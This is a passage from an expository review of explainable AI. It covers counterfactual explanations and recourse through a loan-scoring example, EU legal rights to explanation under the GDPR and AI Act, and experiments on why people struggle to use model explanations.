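Letting developers ask their own questions may help more. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looked for faults in programs that had learned by trial and error. Some could request video clips of particular behaviour, while others saw a fixed summary. Those who could make requests did better, and six of the eight changed their first guess about the fault after seeing the clips they requested.

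## Could people affected by a decision use an explanation to change it?

Unlike a developer, who can change a faulty model, a rejected loan applicant can only change her own circumstances or dispute the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that for either purpose she needs to know what would have led to a different decision, not how the model works internally. For example, she might learn that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. A counterfactual explanation like this one describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

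Suppose a bank calculates

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of pounds − 0.5 × open loans − 1.5

and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. This linear formula stands in for a neural network, so that the answers are easy to check. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one open loan scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the bank rejects her. These are some of the alternatives:

| Income | Open loans | Score | Bank's decision |
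|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1 | −0.8 | Reject |
| £30,000 | 0 | −0.3 | Reject |
| £50,000 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| £37,500 | 0 | 0 | Approve |

An income of £50,000 would be enough, and so would an income of £37,500 with the loan repaid. Repaying the loan alone would not be enough.

### Searching for the smallest change

Nobody can read such answers off a real network, so software has to search for them. Wachter and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves

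min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the new input x′, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first part penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The software solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

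For the applicant, y′ is 0. Suppose only her income can change, and each £10,000 of change adds 1 to the distance. With λ = 1, the best solution is to change nothing, because the penalty for missing the target is too small to justify a change. With λ = 10 the answer is about £46,900, with λ = 100 it is about £49,700, and it approaches £50,000 as λ grows.

When several features can change, the software needs a way to compare pounds with loans. Wachter and colleagues suggest

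d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. This distance also tends to favour changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the explanation easier to read.

The choice of distance can change the advice the applicant gets, even when her circumstances and the bank's formula stay the same. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £10,000 for income and 1 for loans, raising her income from £30,000 to £50,000 has a distance of 20/10 = 2. Raising it to £37,500 and repaying the loan has a distance of 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the software recommends that. If the MAD for income is £20,000 instead, the distances are 1 and 1.375, and the software recommends raising her income to £50,000.

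Wachter and colleagues studied a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest changes to a student's data that would make the network predict an average grade. When they measured the changes by ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data used 0 for white and 1 for black. After they allowed only 0 and 1 for race, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each change by the feature's spread in the data brought the grades back into a normal range.

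The corrected search also changed the race of both Black students in the paper's table to white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the predictions depended on race, which could help someone contest a decision. However, a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

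A counterfactual explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since anyone who can run the model can enter the new values and check the result. A positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients score, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output. But a true counterfactual can still be useless, because with photographs the search for one finds adversarial images, in which a change too small to see switches the network's answer. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

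### Who chooses among the answers?

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one might depend on something they can't change. But someone still has to choose which ones to show, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that this gives decision makers unchecked power. The bank could tell the applicant about the £50,000 target without mentioning that repaying the loan would lower it to £37,500. The explanation would be true, but she would have no way of knowing there was an easier option.

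To choose a good explanation, the bank would need to know whether she could work longer hours or had savings to repay the loan. It would therefore have to collect more information about her life to give an explanation meant to respect her autonomy.

Showing her every option would avoid this but could reveal the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret. If she knows that the score is linear, she can work out the whole rule from the two answers in the table: the bank requires £37,500 plus £12,500 for each open loan. Reconstructing a network would take many more answers, but useful explanations would still conflict with secrecy.

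*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that nearly all existing methods look for changes that are *sufficient* for a different outcome, although an explanation could also describe what is *necessary*. In the example, an income of £50,000 is sufficient, but the applicant might find it more useful to know that nothing will work unless she earns at least £37,500.

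### Changes a person can't make

Recourse is the ability of a person affected by a decision to get a better one by changing something. A counterfactual explanation can be true without offering recourse. If the applicant is a pensioner whose income is fixed at £30,000, the bank would still have approved her at £50,000, but she can only repay the loan. That would leave her score at −0.3, which is too low for approval.

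*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit. For example, if each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.04 to the score, an applicant who falls short by 0.8 needs another £20,000 (0.8/0.04 = 20). The guarantee is weaker in practice because real incomes have limits, and someone with four open loans would need £87,500.

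The paper also shows how one unchangeable feature can leave a person with no recourse. Suppose a lender gives one point each for a steady job, some savings and no open loans, deducts 1.5 points for a past bankruptcy, and requires three points. An applicant with a past bankruptcy can score at most 1.5, so no explanation can help her get a loan unless the lender changes the rule.

### Side effects

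A standard counterfactual explanation assumes that everything it doesn't mention stays the same, but changing one thing often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that counterfactual explanations show people what situation they need to reach, but not what to do to reach it.

Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays £50,000 but needs a car to get to work and buys one on credit. She now has two open loans and scores 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The bank rejects her again, although she reached the income it had named. With two loans she would have needed £62,500.

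Side effects can also make the task easier. If she would repay her loan out of her salary once she earned £40,000, that income would be enough, because her score would be 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. She would not need to earn the £50,000 she was advised to.

Karimi and colleagues proposed searching for the smallest set of actions that leads to the desired decision, including their downstream effects, instead of searching for target values. This requires a causal model of how changing one feature affects the others. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) explains that the recommendations that can be made depend on how much of this causal knowledge is available.

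This causal knowledge is hard to get. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that finds actions likely to work using only a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others but not by how much. A bank may not have even that graph, because it knows its own formula but not whether a particular applicant would need a car.

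### Other hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions* lists several more conditions that counterfactual explanations need in order to be useful. It applies the same criticism to the "principal reasons" that lenders in the United States have long had to give, since these also pick out a few features and leave out the rest. Each assumption could fail for the loan applicant:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
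|---|---|
| The change corresponds to a clear action | "Earn £20,000 more" doesn't show her how to do it |
| The training data show how to compare changes | Incomes may vary widely between people, although few people can raise their own |
| A feature matters only for this decision | Repaying the loan may use up savings that she needs for rent |
| The model is monotonic, so more income never hurts | A network might approve her at £50,000 and reject her at £60,000 |
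| There are only two outcomes | A score of 0 might get her a loan at a very high interest rate |

The advice also holds only if the model stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a year to reach one of her targets, and the bank retrains its model in the meantime. If the constant in the formula moves from −1.5 to −1.7, an income of £50,000 with one loan scores −0.2, and so does an income of £37,500 without a loan. The bank would now reject her whichever target she had reached, even though its advice was correct when she received it. Wachter and colleagues had promised only to show what would change the result under the current model. That is a serious restriction for someone who has to plan a year ahead, unless the bank agrees to honour its earlier answer.

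### Few tests on people

There is little evidence that counterfactual explanations are easy to understand, although organisations that want to use them say they are, according to the survey of recourse. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods for producing them and found that researchers had tested only 21 per cent on users. They considered the shortcomings in evaluation serious enough to block scientific progress in the field.

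In the user tests described earlier, only about half of Xuan and colleagues' participants could correctly judge a statement against a counterfactual explanation. Neither Hase and Bansal nor Jalali and colleagues found clear evidence that such explanations help people predict a model's output.

All three experiments measured whether people understood or could predict a model, but not whether a rejected applicant could use the explanation to get a better decision, which is the main aim of recourse. A direct test would have to follow real applicants who received explanations until they applied again, and compare their results with those of applicants who received an ordinary rejection letter.

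### The dispute over a right to explanation

A person can use an explanation only if the organisation provides one. In the European Union, the main law on this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

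The GDPR mentions an explanation in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. Recitals are part of the preamble, which guides how the law is interpreted and does not create binding rights by itself. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers disagreed about what that meant. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of such decisions, while Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that it contained a right to "legibility".

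Wachter and colleagues repeated in their paper on counterfactuals that there was no binding right to an explanation, and added that even if there were, it would cover only a narrow set of fully automated decisions. To get around the dispute, they proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, whatever the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a customer's request for an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment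 behind the refusal.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose, among other things, its mathematical formula. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

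The Court also suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the Austrian judges. The customer must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. A bank that mentioned only income might therefore fall short if it had also used her age or address.

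Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. A company that believes the information is protected has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court of Justice found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. This may be easier to achieve than helping them qualify next time. Suppose an applicant earns £37,500 and has no open loans, but the bank's records still show a loan she has repaid, so she scores −0.5 instead of 0. If the explanation mentions the loan, she can point out the error and ask for a new decision without changing her finances.

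### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that can also apply when a person, such as a loan officer, bases a decision on a system's output. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

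Article 86 applies only to decisions involving the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in the annex's second category. The annex includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article supplements the GDPR, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

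The starting date of Article 86 of the AI Act is not entirely clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that provisions the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

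But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore hear that no system yet counts as high-risk under Annex III. The amended Act also largely exempts systems in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps an older model unchanged might avoid the duty to explain even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

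The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. A bank could name income and open loans as the main elements without revealing that an income of £37,500 and no open loans would have been enough for approval.

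## Why were explanations hard to act on?

People who received explanations were often little better at predicting a model's outputs, catching its errors or finding its faults than people who received none. Many people also failed at these tasks when the explanations were correct by design, so unfaithful heatmaps can't be the whole reason. Researchers have proposed several other causes, most with some experimental support, but none accounts for all the results.

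### An answer to a different question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about how people explain things to each other. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suggested the most important result is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ, not everything that caused P.

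Feature attributions also depend on a comparison, but the software usually chooses it. In the loan example, the bank added 0.04 to the score for each £1,000 of income, subtracted 0.5 for each open loan, and rejected an applicant with £30,000 and one loan. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000 and has two loans, while her neighbour, whom the bank approved, earns £40,000 and has none:

| Compared with | Effect of her income | Effect of her loans | Difference in score |
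|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Her neighbour | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Both rows are faithful to the model. SHAP with random draws gives the first row, in which her single loan counts in her favour. She needs the second row, in which the loan counts against her, to learn why the bank approved her neighbour and not her.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) summarises Miller's finding that people select only some causes when they explain something, often in a biased way. LIME also selects, but it picks the features with the largest weights and has no information about what the user already knows. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that, by the standards people apply to each other, an explanation may only need to satisfy the listener, even if it isn't factual. Designers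 who followed those standards would again produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average, to learn what professionals want to know. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Both groups looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what they would do and what information they would use.

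The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. Only two of the 12 kinds concern how the facts of a case led to the output: which facts the model used, and how other facts would have changed the result. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can supply these. The other ten include where the data came from, what published guidelines recommend, what colleagues did with the system's advice, and how to get help when something is wrong. One doctor would view a colleague's rejection of the system's advice differently depending on whether the colleague was a pain specialist or a junior doctor. A teacher who saw that the system was 95 per cent accurate wanted to know what happened to the other 5 per cent.

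Half of the 60 kinds of action were mental, such as comparing the output with other knowledge, and these made up about 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 instances the researchers counted. One doctor could only think of trusting the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." Counting trust as an action is generous, because more trust is only useful if the system deserves it.

The study was small and its scenarios were hypothetical. Participants mentioned outside references, such as guidelines and research papers, more than any other kind of information, but the mock-up had a search bar for finding them, which may have prompted participants to mention them. Giving people the information they ask for may also not improve their decisions. Answering the right question may be necessary, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Counterfactual explanations answer a contrastive question directly,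 yet experiments have found no clear evidence that they help people predict what a model will do.

### Evidence the user couldn't judge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that an explanation can't improve a decision unless the user already knows something about the task. Their argument uses three functions of an input X:

- f(X) is the correct answer.
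- g(X) is the model's answer.
- z(X) is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same.

A doctor who uses a model's advice wants the correct answer, so she needs to notice when the model is wrong. But methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients compute their explanations from the model alone. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help a person predict the model's answer when it is hidden. Once she has seen that answer, however, she can't learn anything more from the explanation about the correct answer, or about whether the model is wrong, unless she brings knowledge of her own. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can give, so nothing else computed from the model could improve on it.

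Researchers have given the example of an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding any human language. The alien can learn from a heatmap highlighting "basketball" that the model associates this string of symbols with sport but, unlike a human reader, cannot tell whether the association is correct.

Knowing that a feature shouldn't matter, such as race in a prediction of reoffending, can help a user spot an error. It also helps to know which direction a feature should count in, for instance if a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

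An explanation might also teach a user something new. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Few users would guess this, and many would dismiss it as a mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest also telling users about the model's errors, for example that it is right 90 per cent of the time when it relies on "Chicago".

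They also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw an artificial model's prediction and which of the two facts had influenced it more. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the facts "feature A" and "feature B", so these people couldn't use their own knowledge. They agreed with the model 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for those who saw the real names.

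Among those who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They judged people who were either young and well educated or older and poorly educated. For these cases, their own beliefs pointed to the answer that education suggested:

| Model's prediction | Fact highlighted | Agreed with the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As they would expect | Education | 90.71 |
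| As they would expect | Age | 83.57 |
| The opposite | Age | 25.00 |
| The opposite | Education | 22.14 |

Changing only the explanation, as in the first two rows, changed agreement by about seven percentage points. Whether the prediction matched what people already believed made a difference of about 60 points. People applied their knowledge mostly to the prediction and hardly at all to the explanation. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't directly validate their theorems.

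This account fits the results on dog breeds and foxes, where lay people could see the highlighted area but didn't know which differences mattered. It also implies that explanations can help fewer users than one might expect. A person who knows the correct answer can see the model's error without an explanation, and a person who knows nothing about the task can't use one, so only people with some knowledge of the task but not the answer can benefit. Developers are an exception, because they may know the correct answers but want to find out what the model is doing, which they can learn from an explanation of g.

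The theorem covers only explanations computed from the model alone, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from showing labelled training examples, whose labels come from outside the model.

### When checking costs more than accepting

Users who know enough to check an explanation may still not find checking worth the effort. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For a single decision, they consider this more important than whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

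Highlighted text lets a user check some answers but not others. If a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born, the user can confirm its answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm. If the model is asked whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The user has to read the whole review to find out, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

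Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and checked for complementary performance, which means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. In 21 of the tasks, people with explanations did not achieve it. In three more they did, but they also did when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. People achieved it in all of the remaining five, which were the only tasks where Fok and Weld judged that people could use the explanation to verify the answer.

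The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The match is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately varied whether users could verify the answer. They acknowledge exceptions, such as explanations that reveal a glaring error, but argue that these are rare because a model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a user who rejects the reason may throw away a correct answer.

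In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran experiments that varied how much effort it took to check an AI's advice. They argue that overreliance is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, and accept the advice if checking isn't worth it.

In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, although the researchers had predicted that it would help on the larger ones. On mazes of 50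 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

Another group saw the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the drawn route, and about as often as those who saw no explanation. In a small test, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

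This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the drawn and written routes differed only in how hard they were to use. But it may not apply to heatmaps. A route through a maze is a proof that the user can check against the walls. Every wrong answer in the experiment came with a visible flaw, whereas a heatmap for a wrong diagnosis can look much like one for a correct diagnosis. Many important decisions allow no such proof, however clear the explanation is, because they depend on things nobody can verify yet, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

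If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer could also try to make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI with 75 per cent accuracy suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Some workers saw this at once, while others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

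| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) | – | 64 | 48 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Correct overall (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Making people think first reduced their overreliance on the AI but barely changed their overall accuracy, which implies they also made less use of its correct advice. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. People also did worse in these cases when they used a design they liked and trusted more. Being made to think significantly helped people choose the best replacement when the AI was wrong, but only if they said they enjoy demanding mental work.

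Everyone who had the AI's help also saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people thought harder about the explanation or about the photograph. Effort affects how people use advice, but demanding more effort isn't a substitute for an explanation that is easy to check.

### Feeling informed

People have little reason to check an explanation if they already think they understand it. One form of this is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how an everyday device works until they have to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in a supervised study with 40 people and an online one with 107. Participants without a technical background used SHAP explanations of individual cases to work out how a model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding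 fell once the researchers examined it.

A hard test can make anyone less confident, so a fall in confidence doesn't prove that people had misunderstood the model. The cases where confidence didn't match measured performance are more worrying. The data scientists, for example, missed most of the planted problems but were confident that they understood the charts.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, asked whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. Online workers solved chess puzzles based on two tactics while a chess program recommended moves. One group saw only the recommendations, another also saw empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw useful ones instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Afterwards, everyone solved test puzzles without help.

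The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). Solving one in two moves scored about 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and about 0.102 if it took 48.

| Explanation during practice | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had seen useful explanations did significantly better in the test than those who had seen empty ones. But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought the program had explained its moves. A researcher using only a questionnaire would have missed the difference in test performance.

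In Shymanski and colleagues' study, the group with useful explanations did not do significantly better in the test than the group with none, though the difference was close to significant. The researchers had also expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanation, but they found no such effect. With about 30 people in each group, the questionnaire could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. An earlier, smaller study they cite found that empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones, so the evidence is mixed. Shymanski and colleagues also wrote their explanations themselves, and these taught chess tactics without describing how the program chose its moves.

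The people with empty explanations may have done badly simply because they had learned nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that false confidence causes bad decisions either.

### How rarely researchers tested on users

Researchers could have discovered many of these problems earlier by testing their methods with the intended users. Miller and his co-authors looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found that none reported such a test.

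Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger collection. They found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

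This figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" followed by words such as "test", "trial" or "experiment", but not "study". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "40 participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Keane and colleagues' review of counterfactual methods found nearly the same share. About a fifth is a better estimate for papers that propose new methods, which is still low for a field meant to help people understand something.

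Many of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Given the results on chess, such answers are weak evidence of whether an explanation is useful.

People struggled even in the experiments that researchers did run, so a lack of testing can't be the only reason explanations were hard to act on. DARPA's programme tested its systems on thousands of people and found only modest benefits. Testing can show that an explanation doesn't work, but researchers still have to find out why and design a better one.

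What the test measures also matters. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise studies that ask which of two explanations is "better" without saying what the user is trying to do. They also cite evidence that success at forward simulation does not reliably predict success on real tasks. An engineer looking for a fault may need a long, highly faithful explanation, while someone making a quick decision may prefer a short one that is slightly less faithful. A method that does best in a test designed for one of these users may therefore not suit the other.
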